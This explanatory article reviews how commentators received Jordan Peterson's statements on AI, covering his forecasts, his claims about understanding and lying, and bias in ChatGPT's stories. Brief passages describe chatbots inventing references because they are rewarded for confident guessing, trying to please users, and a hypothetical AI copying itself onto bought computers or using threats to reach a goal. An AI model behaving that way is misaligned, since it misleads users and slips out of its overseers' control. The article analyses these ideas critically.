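# Criticism and reception of Jordan Peterson's statements on AI

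## What has Peterson said about AI, and who has responded?

Jordan Peterson is a Canadian clinical psychologist, author and podcaster who has warned publicly about artificial intelligence since before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He became famous in 2016 for videos opposing a Canadian law on gender expression, wrote the bestseller *12 Rules for Life* (2018), and later left the University of Toronto for lectures and podcasts. The Hoover Institution's *The Importance Of Being Ethical, With Jordan Peterson* (2022) describes him as one of the most influential voices in the "anti-woke" movement, and Peter Robinson, who interviewed him there, said that young conservatives very likely see him as a hero. His remarks on AI therefore reach a large audience that began following him for other reasons.

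Peterson has said that large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, will soon overtake people. He has also said that ChatGPT, which runs on one of these models, tells lies, and he accuses its makers of giving it a political slant. Most public responses have come from news sites, podcast guests and users of internet forums, while AI researchers have hardly responded.

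### The remarks, from self-driving cars to alignment

The earliest of these remarks comes from a talk about self-driving cars, before ChatGPT existed. A person who learns something has to show or explain it to others, who then have to practise it. But when one of ten million cars with the same hardware and a wireless link learns a lesson, Peterson argued, all of them have it. He concluded that machines of this kind would go from a little bit smart to enormously smart almost overnight. This end point is usually called superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. An American radio programme, 1A's *The peril and opportunity of artificial superintelligence*, reported that researchers disagree on whether it is years away, decades away or possible at all.

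In November 2022 Peterson hosted the chip designer Jim Keller and the icon carver Jonathan Pageau on his podcast. The Jordan B. Peterson Podcast's *AI* presents the episode as a debate on whether to fear smarter technology or encourage it. Peterson asked how a program could make sense of a story without a body or desires of its own. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI*, he also called the development of AI "unstoppable", arguing that so many people are driving it that losing even a key player would barely slow it.

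About three months after ChatGPT's release, an audience member in London, Ontario, asked Peterson what AI would do to humanity over the next five years. Hummel recounts in *Jordan Peterson's Dire Warning About A.I* that Peterson told the crowd to get its act together before "the giants" arrived, and said of the coming inventions, "That's not next year, that's tomorrow." His more immediate worries were that a lonely person might fall in love with a chatbot and that someone might release a fake video of a presidential candidate just before election night.

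By then Peterson regularly used ChatGPT. On May 15, 2023, The Daily Wire published *ChatGPT and the Dawn of Computerized Hyper-Intelligence*, his interview with the technology entrepreneur Brian Roemmele. In the transcript published as Petersonsphere's *ChatGPT*, Peterson says he questions the program much as he would a person. Critics of such talk call it anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human beliefs, motives or feelings. In July 2023, Mind Matters' *The Bigger the Toy, the Smarter You Ought to Be* noted that he was speaking about AI increasingly often and shared a ten-minute clip in which he called humanity "primitive children on the ethical front with the tools of gods".

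Peterson's sharpest statement on AI is *Christ Prefigured—and the Demons of AI*, a November 2023 essay extracted from his book *We Who Wrestle with God*, then in preparation. In it, he accused ChatGPT's makers of layering propaganda over what the program had learned from text. According to a note at the head of the essay, Peterson had shared it with Elon Musk, who agreed to publicise it on X, which Musk owns.

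Elon Musk was Peterson's guest on July 22, 2024, in an interview at Tesla's Texas factory. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk To Sit Down For Exclusive Interview* had announced that it would appear on the company's own service and on X. AI was one of many topics. Musk described a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who, according to Musk, expects people to eventually upload their minds to computers. Faithwire (2024) quotes Peterson as replying that there is "not much difference between that and the death of humanity". The interview drew more than 18 million views on X, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reveals he's a 'Cultural Christian' in conversation with Jordan Peterson* (2024).

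Two conversations from early 2025 seem calmer in tone. Metacast's *Ethics, Power, and Progress* (2025) lists a January 16 episode with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on how AI will shape society and what morality people should build into the future. On March 15 Peterson spoke with the philosopher Jacob Howland. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Ancient Stories That Bridge The Heavens & The Earth* (2025), he brings up the alignment problem, which he describes as how to ensure that autonomous intelligences make human well-being a priority, perhaps their top one. He said the two men ended up talking mostly about Athens and Jerusalem, meaning reason and faith. He also said that he used language models a good deal, that a colleague had helped him program several custom ones, and that they were "uncanny machines". He said that neither he nor anyone else had any idea where they were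 headed, a more modest position than the one he took in London two years before.

Peterson has no known remarks on AI from late 2025 or 2026, though he may well have mentioned it somewhere in his hours-long podcasts. All his known statements predate the models now in use.

### How a language model is trained

Several disputes over Peterson's remarks depend on how a program like ChatGPT produces its text. Its training has two main steps.

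The first step is text prediction. The program is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose strengths, called weights or parameters, begin as random numbers. During training the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it works with fragments of words.) The training procedure then compares this guess with the word that actually follows. Keller explained the correction to Peterson in engineer's terms: take the difference between the output and the expected output, call it the error, divide it up across the layers of the network, and adjust each layer so that the next answer comes out better. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true word, averaged over the whole text:

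error = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word t | all the words before it)

Here T is the number of words. If the network gave the true word a probability of one in four, the error on that word is about 1.39. If training raises the probability to one in two, the error falls to about 0.69. Over billions of words, these small corrections give the network grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of apparent reasoning, because all of them help it predict the next word. To write, the finished model predicts a word, adds it to the input and predicts again.

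Peterson described this step in his "Demons of AI" essay. He started from the Markov chain, a decades-old device that estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before, and asked the reader to imagine the same process extended to phrases, sentences and paragraphs. This is a fair description of the task, which he qualified with "roughly speaking", but a poor guide to the mechanism. A simple Markov chain uses a table of which words followed which, and the table is useless for long passages because almost any run of twenty words is new. A large language model has no such table. It computes its probabilities from the whole preceding passage, often thousands of words, so it can continue a text that nobody has written before.

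After the first step, a model can continue text but is an unreliable assistant, and it may respond to a question with more questions. The second step, preference training, turns it into something like ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This stage shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and much of what look like its values. Newer models also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but the manner of the ChatGPT that Peterson was arguing with in 2023 came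 mainly from these two steps. When he accuses its makers of adding a layer of propaganda, he is talking about the second step, though a slant can also enter at the first because the training text is itself slanted.

Pageau told Keller that if people have to rate the machine's answers, then the intelligence still comes from people, and so does the "care", his word for the sense that one thing matters more than another. Keller replied with the example of AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its makers trained it partly on records of human games and partly by having copies of the program play one another and learn from the moves that won. Keller said the copies started from random moves, which is true of a later version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), that used no human games and still surpassed people. Pageau answered that such programs were still experimenting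 in order to win the game. Both had a point, because self-play shows that a machine's skill need not come from human examples, but AlphaGo's goal of winning came from its designers.

Keller also unintentionally showed how hard it is to avoid anthropomorphism. When Pageau said that a child learns because it is trying to live, Keller objected that the weights in a neural network are not trying to live, and went on to say that they are trying to reduce the error.

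### The people who answered

Much of the published response to Peterson on AI simply passes on his statements. This coverage is decent evidence of what he said, but of little else. Hummel, writing for the business site Leaders.com, described the London warning with evident sympathy and quoted only Peterson. The Daily Wire, a conservative media company, distributes his podcast and has an obvious interest in it. Faithwire, a religious news site, reported the exchange about uploading minds in a piece on Musk's alarm over AI, but wrongly said that Musk helped establish ChatGPT. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

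Religious commentators have engaged with him somewhat more. Mind Matters, a site published by the Discovery Institute, best known for promoting intelligent design, concluded from the "tools of gods" clip that more powerful technology demands more virtue and self-control from its users. Its interest in Peterson predates the AI question, and it has also covered his plans for a free-speech platform and his disputes over what he posts online. After the Musk interview, it noted, as Faithwire did not, that Musk builds AI systems despite sharing the worry about AI. The religious site Anglican Ink republished the "Demons of AI" essay. Libertarian writers and academics have argued with Peterson on other subjects, but it is unclear how far either group has taken up his views on AI.

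The Spectator Australia complained that Peterson hectored Musk, talked over him and had closed his mind to new ideas. This criticises his manner as an interviewer and has no bearing on whether his claims about AI are right.

The most substantial answers came from guests on his own podcast, above all from Keller, who designed processors at Apple and AMD and ran hardware engineering for Tesla's Autopilot. Keller did not reassure Peterson about the speed of AI progress. He put the human brain at about 10^18 operations a second and the largest AI computers of the day at about 10^16, a hundredfold gap, but warned that the brain figure could be completely wrong. He predicted that within ten years a computer that one of his friends could easily afford would be as smart as a human, and that a model running on it could buy a hundred more such computers and copy itself.

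Keller disagreed with the pessimists about motive. He said that people do not wake up wanting to stamp out all the cats, and that very intelligent machines would likewise pursue their own interests and leave people to theirs. Peterson restated this fairly, as the objection that doomsayers assume a fight over fixed resources. He then raised a different danger, arguing that people will certainly build AI weapons and that the systems best at destroying human beings might win, whether or not resources are scarce. Keller replied that weapons need very little intelligence to become far deadlier than they are, and that existing arsenals can already do more than enough damage. Pageau was not reassured, suggesting that nuclear deterrence held because each side could recognise itself in the other. He doubted that people and superintelligent machines would recognise themselves in each other.

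Keller's comparison with cats is the weak part of his case. Humans have wiped out many species without ill will, by clearing land they wanted for something else. An AI could be indifferent to people and still do them great harm.

Roemmele was a more agreeable guest. The Daily Wire describes him as a scientist, researcher, analyst and entrepreneur whose publication, *Multiplex*, advocates accepting AI. Early in the interview, he praised Peterson's questions, agreed with him and elaborated. He did not comment on Peterson's story that a Google system had taught itself a language in a morning.

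Forum users made the bluntest criticism. When a transcript of the self-driving-car talk appeared on a discussion forum, one user called Peterson a complete layman whose opinion counted for little, and doubted that he was describing the kind of runaway self-improvement that worries AI theorists. Another replied that celebrities reach people experts don't and often explain ideas in words more people can follow, so the forum should be glad when one of them gets something right. A third said they would not give Bill Gates's or Musk's opinion much more weight than any other layman's. These are passing comments by people whose expertise is unknown, though the first raises a technical point about what Peterson meant.

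No AI researcher is known to have published a reply to Peterson by name. Roemmele comes closest, since Peterson introduced him as an artificial intelligence researcher, but he was a friendly guest and his background is in business. Keller, who builds chips that run AI models, began his part of the conversation by saying that he was technically not an AI researcher. Specialists have written a great deal about superintelligence and whether chatbots understand what they write, and much of it is relevant to Peterson's claims, but they were not writing about him.

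## Was Peterson's forecast of imminent superintelligence wrong?

No known recording or transcript shows Peterson saying that AI will surpass people within about a year. The closest is an answer he gave in London, Ontario, in early 2023, when he told the audience that the change was coming "tomorrow", not next year. He was about right if he meant that AI would soon beat most people at many written tasks, but wrong about the date if he meant superintelligence, since no released AI had reached it by December 2026. Still, AI has improved so quickly since 2023 that his alarm looks more reasonable now than it did then.

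### What he predicted

In London, Peterson told people to build an ark because laboratories were preparing things, which he expected tomorrow, that would "make everything so far look like nothing has happened". He did not say that they would be smarter than people, or name anything that a listener could check. Hummel, who reported the answer, also wrote that Peterson expected more powerful AIs in the coming months or years and suspected that the technology would be more powerful than anyone can imagine within a decade. Neither statement is a direct quotation, so the ten-year timeframe may be Hummel's interpretation. Still, a reader of this short article could put Peterson's timeframe anywhere from one day to ten years.

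Peterson may have given a one-year forecast somewhere else. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a user called peter recommended a YouTube clip of Peterson whose title included the claim that ChatGPT and AI "WILL TAKE OVER". The recommendation appeared in *Has anyone tried OpenAI's chatGPT yet?*, a thread on a forum for readers of fantasy novels. According to the user, Peterson had asked ChatGPT for a thirteenth rule to add to the twelve in his book, and it wrote one in three seconds. Peterson said the result would have fooled him if he had not known that he did not write it. The user mentioned no date for the takeover, and those who replied argued about cheating students and fake news rather than Peterson. No journalist or researcher seems to have responded to a one-year forecast by him either, as one would expect if he never made one.

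Elon Musk did make such a forecast. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes him as telling the Norwegian fund manager Nicolai Tangen that AI would be "smarter than any one human" probably around the end of 2025. Within five years, he said, it would be smarter than every human on earth, presumably meaning everyone combined. He had previously expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, in 2029. Morris remarked that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, and that he was then trying to establish his chatbot, Grok.

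Peterson interviewed Musk three months after that forecast, so a viewer could easily misremember Musk's prediction as Peterson's. But Morris criticized Musk's record, not Peterson's.

### The claim about "overnight"

In his "overnight" remark about self-driving cars, Peterson forecast the speed of a jump in AI ability but did not say when it would begin. A jump from modest to far-superhuman AI within days or months is called a fast takeoff, or "FOOM" on some forums.

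The forum user who called Peterson a complete layman took FOOM to mean rapid self-improvement, which is at most loosely related to Peterson's example of cars learning as a group. The user was also unimpressed by Peterson's other example, in which advertisers infer from a woman's browsing that she is pregnant before she has told her family. The user wrote that this takes a lot of data and some pattern recognition, but no serious AI.

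Another user replied that people use FOOM for two ideas. One is recursive self-improvement, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In this idea, a machine that can design better machines starts a chain of ever better designers. The other is that the human level is not a special barrier, so a machine may pass it quickly. This user's example was AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go after three days of training, only a year or two after a computer first beat a professional player. AlphaZero did not redesign itself, so it shows that a machine can pass the human level quickly without self-improvement. The user thought Peterson was getting at this second idea with his fleet of cars. When someone quoted the "overnight" line in the thread, a user who seems to be the original critic admitted overlooking it and called it "a nod in the right direction".

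The second user had the better of this exchange, and some arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. If each of ten million cars learns one lesson a day and shares it, every car gains ten million lessons a day. That is an enormous multiplier but a fixed one, and in practice it would be much smaller because many cars would learn the same lesson. The fleet learns no faster next year than it does this year. With self-improvement, the speed of progress depends on the ability A that the machine has already reached. In the simplest version,

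dA/dt = k × A

where k is a constant, and ability doubles at regular intervals. If progress depends on A² instead, the solution runs off to infinity at a finite time, which is the mathematical picture behind talk of an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows which equation, if any, describes AI. But Peterson's argument about sharing lessons does not lead to either of them.

Carmakers have since built fleets that work roughly as Peterson described, though more slowly. The companies collect recordings from their cars, retrain the driving software centrally and send the new version to every vehicle. The cars drive better but have not become enormously smart, because what the software learns about driving mostly doesn't help with other tasks. General ability came from language models instead. Peterson's point about copying applies to them, since whatever a model learns in training is available to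 every copy at once.

### Keller's timetable

Peterson had a relative who was better informed about the pace of AI. In the Roemmele interview, as transcribed by Petersonsphere, he said that Jim Keller is his brother-in-law and that they had talked a fair bit about Keller's work on AI chips.

Keller told Peterson on the podcast in 2022 that AI was moving fast, but he did not say it was about to arrive. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said the progress of the previous five years had taken people by surprise. He cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that progress accelerates, and guessed that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take five to ten years. When Pageau objected that developing AI takes immense amounts of money, energy and time, Keller replied that this was temporary. He said a supercomputer that costs millions of dollars becomes a ten-dollar item in about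 thirty years.

That figure allows a rough check of his prediction that a computer as smart as a human would be affordable within ten years. A fall from ten million dollars to ten is about twenty halvings, so the price halves every eighteen months. At that rate, the same money buys a hundred times as much computing after ten years. Keller put the gap between the largest AI computers and the brain at a hundredfold, so the largest machines would catch up around 2032. A computer that one of his friends could easily afford would take longer, unless progress sped up as he expected. He also said that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a couple of orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten moves the date by five years.

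Raw computing power has been a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive. In 2024 Musk's company xAI assembled about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second on AI work. Together they can perform about 10^20 operations a second, a hundred times Keller's figure for the brain, yet no AI of that year could do everything that people can.

Keller was cautious about what AI could do at the time, saying that most programs were still rudimentary compared with humans and that a language model writing at length would gradually stop making sense. His ten-year forecast runs until 2032, so it is too early to call it wrong.

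### How the forecast has held up

By early 2024, a year after the London answer, AI was better than most people at many written tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, passed a simulated American bar exam, and OpenAI put its score around the top tenth of candidates. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that this comparison overstated the model's performance, and that its essays were closer to the middle. But the candidates were people who had been to law school, and most people would fail the exam.

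Peterson's own evidence was weaker. He told Roemmele that ChatGPT passes the Turing test, meaning that people cannot tell it from a human in conversation, and cited a new study in which, he said, patients preferred it to doctors. He probably meant one that John Ayers and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023. In that study, health professionals, not patients, compared written answers to questions from an online forum. They preferred the chatbot's answers almost four times out of five, which is impressive for a written task but does not show that patients prefer it to a visit to the doctor.

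The chatbots of the time also made elementary mistakes. In the thread that peter started, another user asked ChatGPT how the hero of the forum's favourite novels defeats the villain. ChatGPT answered that he made a "Staff of Power", which does not exist in the books.

As a forecast of AI that beats everyone at nearly everything, "tomorrow" was badly wrong a year later. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., October 2023) tested models on real problems in open-source software, and the best model solved about 2 per cent of them. Two years after that, AI was still poor at most paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 per cent of them. Musk's forecast, which had about two months left to run at that point, also failed.

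By late 2026 AI had become far more capable. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. The next best models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21 per cent. The index consists of projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and hardly anyone has the skills to do two-fifths of them to a professional standard.

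In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what the best people had managed. A proof found with AI in November 2026 settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the work needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, grows as n to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) describes the result.

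The modest version of Peterson's forecast is therefore easily correct. The strong version still fails, because the best released model falls short of professionals on nearly three in five of the freelance projects, all of which are computer work. Two founders of Google DeepMind, both optimistic about the pace of progress, also describe AGI as still to come. The Free Press Journal reported in *It's Soon* (October 2026) that Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer". In November, Shane Legg put the chance of a basic form of AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

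Both men have a commercial interest in AI, and both were forecasting something less than superintelligence. Legg's date is still striking because it was little more than a year away. A prediction in early 2023 of human-level AI within a year would have been badly wrong, but by late 2026 a leading researcher thought something close to it more likely than not.

### Date, direction and the ark

Peterson deserves limited credit for the direction of his forecast. Plenty of people expected AI to become much more powerful by early 2023, and Hummel said the general view was that the technology was both very promising and very dangerous. Peterson also never named a year, so his forecast cannot be wrong about the date. His claim that the change would come overnight looks less accurate so far. AI went from failing at nearly all freelance projects to succeeding at two-fifths of them in thirteen months,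 which is remarkably quick but not a fast takeoff.

One of his smaller predictions in London, that a fake video of a presidential candidate would appear, came closer to coming true. In January 2024, less than a year later, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls used audio rather than video and targeted a primary rather than a general election, but they were the kind of deception he had described.

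His defenders can answer that his point was to make people prepare, whatever the date. By Hummel's account, he thought society could be protected only if people became as wise as their technology is powerful. Mind Matters understood him the same way and noted that he drew on the psychologist Carl Jung for the idea. Both were writing in 2023, so neither was excusing a missed date, but their reading supports the defence. Preparing for a disaster is worthwhile when its probability multiplied by the damage exceeds the burden of preparing. For a large enough disaster, that can be true even when the probability is low and the date unknown, and the preparation is useful only if it is finished before the disaster comes.

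This defends his advice better than it defends the word "tomorrow". A person who wants to become wiser can start at any time, but a student choosing a profession or a government drafting a law needs to know whether superintelligence is one year away or fifteen, and Peterson gave them nothing to plan with. False urgency also makes later warnings less credible. A listener who took him literally in 2023 would have had good reason to discount his next warning a year later, when the largest improvements were still to come.

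## Does Peterson mistake language models for minds?

Peterson's theory of language models is more careful than the way he talks about them. In a May 2023 interview with Brian Roemmele, he argued that ChatGPT only mimics understanding, and gave a reasoned account of what it lacked. But he also talked about disciplining the program, and six months later, in the essay "Demons of AI", he accused it of lying about its motives. The talk of discipline does little harm, but the accusation is a mistake because a chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence of anything, including deceit.

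### The clever child

The automatic transcript on Petersonsphere does not identify speakers, but Peterson's stories make him easy to recognise. He had asked ChatGPT about an Egyptian papyrus that describes a sexual episode in a battle between two gods. ChatGPT quickly returned suitable quotations, followed by moral commentary on the content. After Peterson "gave it hell", its output included an apology, and later answers contained less moral commentary, though he occasionally had to remind it. He said it reacted like "a super intelligent child that's trying to please".

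This is a fair description of behaviour, since preference training rewards answers that people like. Scolding ChatGPT can work even if it feels no shame, because the input for each new answer includes the conversation so far, and an angry instruction makes obedient text more probable. In 2023, ChatGPT could take in only a few thousand words at once. Peterson probably had to repeat himself because his earlier scolding was no longer part of the input.

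Hallucinations puzzled him more. He said that 85 to 90 per cent of the references ChatGPT gave him were genuine, that he had looked them all up, and that he could not explain the rest. Roemmele had seen it credit real scientists with papers they never wrote. Peterson then said he saw no real difference between this and creative thinking, and compared hallucinations to a scientist's hypotheses. The comparison works for the first half of creative thought, coming up with something plausible. But a scientist knows that a hypothesis is a guess and goes on to test it. Peterson partly conceded this when he said that people know better than to attribute an idea to a false paper.

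Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a plainer explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of AI award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore gains p points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t) points, guessing would raise the average score only when p was greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, and the model should answer only when it has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. Developers who want high scores on the usual tests end up with models that guess confidently instead of answering "I don't know".

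### Words, pictures and actions

Peterson thought ChatGPT lacked grounding, meaning that neither perception nor action connected its words to the things they refer to. He called it "the ultimate postmodernist" because postmodernists, as he describes them, find meaning only in the relationships between words.

Peterson's argument starts from four kinds of human memory. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to now. Semantic memory holds words and facts, and Peterson thought ChatGPT handled these much as people do. Episodic memory replays events as images, and procedural memory consists of skills. For Peterson, understanding means translating words into images and images into action. For example, someone who hears how another person hurt a hand on a band saw pictures the injury, then uses the saw differently. He credited the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the idea that a computer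 needs a body to understand anything, and concluded that AI would not understand until it had one. He thought engineers were getting close to that.

Such systems were closer than Peterson may have known. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du et al., 2023) had already described a system that turns a written instruction into a short video of a robot doing the task, then works out which movements would produce that video. These steps follow Peterson's sequence almost exactly. Two months after the interview, Google DeepMind announced RT-2, which produces movements without generating a picture first. The company took a model that had learned from text and images on the web and trained it to write out a robot arm's movements as strings of numbers, much as it would write words.

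Some AI systems therefore already understand simple instructions by Peterson's own test. Anyone who doubts this has to say what else understanding requires. Peterson did mention society, emotion and motivation, and admitted that he did not know how robots would acquire the first. His test is also too strict in one respect, because people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images, can still follow stories and heed warnings.

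Text alone may also contain more information about the world than Peterson allowed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, compared language models with vision models. It found that better language models were closer to vision models in which things they represented as similar, though the match was still loose.

Peterson's forecast about honesty has failed. He told Roemmele that engineers would have systems that "actually can't lie" within a couple of years at most, once AI could see as well as people do and they could check its words against images. Chatbots that accept pictures arrived within months and still made things up, sometimes about the pictures. An Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or a logo with an extra stripe.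 The models counted correctly only about 17 per cent of the time, and usually gave the normal version's number. Better vision would fix those errors but not the invented references that bothered Peterson, because no photograph shows whether a journal article exists.

### The black-box dispute

Peterson also told Roemmele that an AI system is "too complex to model" and that each one is unique and incomprehensible. Roemmele said that nobody really understands what happens in the "hidden layer". *Can We Understand AI?* replies to both men. It appeared in Mises Wire, a publication of the Mises Institute, which promotes Austrian economics and opposes state intervention. The article calls Roemmele a pseudoscientist but is gentler with Peterson, who claimed no expertise and was passing on what Jim Keller had told him.

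The article replies that engineers know exactly which numbers a network multiplies and adds, and that even its random choices come from a distribution they have specified. It says there is nothing mysterious about a "hidden" layer, which is simply one that is neither the input nor the output. It also argues that an AI system cannot be too complex to model, because it is itself a model. People understand the world through models, as they understand the atom through Niels Bohr's, so on this argument the most accurate models must be the most understandable. Finally, the article argues that Peterson's claim that most AI programs cannot be reduced to an algorithm makes no sense, because every AI program is an algorithm by definition. It suggests that talk of unknowable AI is an invitation to government intervention.

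The first two points are right. In a basic network, each layer multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, adds constants b and applies a simple function f, so its output is f(Wx + b). The formula is the same for hidden layers. But a person can know every step of a calculation and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights and needs about two operations per weight, or 350 billion, to produce one fragment of a word. Somebody who checked one operation a second would need about 11,000 years, and would still not have an explanation of why the model produced that fragment.

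The third step uses "model" in two senses. ChatGPT runs on a model of text, whereas Peterson meant that nobody has a simpler model of the program itself. Bohr's atom is a poor example for the reply, because physicists replaced that easily understood but not very accurate model with a theory that is far more accurate and much harder to understand. "Algorithm" also has two senses. Peterson evidently meant a short procedure that a person could follow, and he was right that researchers had occasionally extracted one. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, took apart a tiny network that had learned addition on a 113-hour clock. The network turned the numbers into angles and added them by rotation.

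Researchers have since explained parts of much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern of activity for Texas appeared inside the model and led to the answer, Austin. To test whether this pattern explained the answer, they replaced it with the pattern for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

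The same team found one cause of invented references. By default, a pattern in the model makes it decline to answer, but a familiar name switches that pattern off. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this even though the model had too little information about his publications, and the model wrongly attributed a famous paper to him. The researchers said their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

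Roemmele described using long prompts to make ChatGPT play Ingo Swann, a psychic who tried to "remote view" Soviet targets for the US Defense Department. He was delighted by its report on a file drawer in Antarctica, though he guessed that it had drawn on a story or two about ancient structures under the ice. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues, may help explain ChatGPT's performance. It reports a direction of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual helpful character. Pushing three open models away from that character made them readier to adopt other identities, and extreme pushes often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

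On the main point, Peterson was closer to the truth in 2023 than the Mises article, because hardly anyone could then say why a large model had given a particular answer. But "incomprehensible" was too strong. The article is right that people know these systems better than anything else of similar complexity, in the sense that researchers with access to a model can read and change every weight. The experiments on Texas and California depend on this ability, which nobody has with a brain.

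### The language learned before lunch

Peterson gave Roemmele a frightening example of what an incomprehensible system might do. He said that Google's AI could not answer a question in a "relatively obscure" Bangladeshi language, so it taught itself the language in a morning and then learned a thousand more, without being told to. Peterson thought that a machine driven only to answer questions might use any means to answer them, conceivably including death threats.

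Peterson was probably retelling, and embellishing, a *60 Minutes* broadcast from the month before. According to BuzzFeed News, the AI in his story was Google's language model PaLM, and the language was Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers and is hardly obscure. The presenter, Scott Pelley, claimed that PaLM had adapted on its own to a language outside its training. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that it could translate "all of Bengali" after very little prompting, and that a research effort at Google was now aiming for a thousand languages. The thousand languages were therefore a goal for Google's staff, and Peterson seems to have added the detail about the morning.

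Pelley was wrong about the training too. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's paper listed Bengali as 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training data. That is a small share, but it amounts to about 200 million of the 780 billion word fragments PaLM trained on. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Google was impressed that PaLM could translate and answer questions after being trained only to complete sentences.

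Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further in 2022 and said that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English. That was also wrong. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), a paper with two Google-affiliated authors, found 826,933 passages in Bengali and 43,046 matching Bengali and English texts in the training data. Nobody had added these pairs to teach translation. Small models trained without such pairs were much worse at translating into English, but the difference shrank as models grew. Google therefore had some reason to be impressed, since a model as large as PaLM may owe a good part of its skill to something other than these pairs.

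In written testimony to the US Senate, Mitchell (2024) warned that "learning" is only an analogy when people apply it to machines, and compared the process to pressing dough into a mould. Peterson had told Roemmele that, as far as he could tell, AI systems learn the same way people do. Mitchell was correcting the media and the companies, not Peterson, but the correction also applies to his claim. Prompting a finished model does not change its weights, so PaLM did not learn a language while it was answering. AI researchers do take seriously the danger that a capable system could pursue a harmless goal by harmful means, but the Bengali story is not evidence of that danger.

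### The greatest possible story

In the "Demons of AI" essay, Peterson describes an experiment. He reasoned that a program trained on enough stories has extracted the pattern they share, and will present it objectively unless somebody interferes. He asked ChatGPT to write its version of "the greatest possible story" in a thousand words. The hero was a woman called Elara. Since Peterson takes the classic hero to be male, he concluded that somebody had interfered. When he insisted on a man, ChatGPT wrote about Aiden, who defeats a fallen sorcerer with the help of a rogue, a sage and a warrior.

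Peterson then repeated the original question four times in the same tab and four more times after reopening the window, and got a heroine every time. His son got the same results on another account and computer, except for one non-binary hero.

These repeats are some evidence. If ChatGPT chose the hero's sex at random with equal odds, it would produce eight heroines in a row about once in 256 attempts. But the four stories in one tab were not independent, because each became part of the input for the next. The later four may also have shared a conversation. Even if they did not, four heroines out of four is compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with a true share as low as 47 per cent (0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05). Repeating one prompt also shows only how ChatGPT responds to that prompt. Peterson knew a better method, since he had told Roemmele that he asked ChatGPT the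 same question in five different ways, as he used to do with clinical clients.

Much larger studies suggest that he had noticed something real. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation and always in a new conversation. Women typically made up from 65 to more than 80 per cent of the main characters. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) reports that GPT-4, which is more similar to the ChatGPT that Peterson used, made the inventor a woman in 65 per cent of its stories about people who create artificial humans.

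Some evidence also supports his view that the heroines came from the later stage of training. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) found that men led 58 per cent of the human-written stories whose hero had a clear sex, and 64 per cent of those by GPT-2, a model from before preference training became common. Chen and colleagues found men in 82 per cent of stories from the largest version of GPT-2, and suspect that developers' efforts to correct old imbalances went too far. This evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-2 also differs from newer models in size and training text. Comparing one model before and after preference training would be a fairer test.

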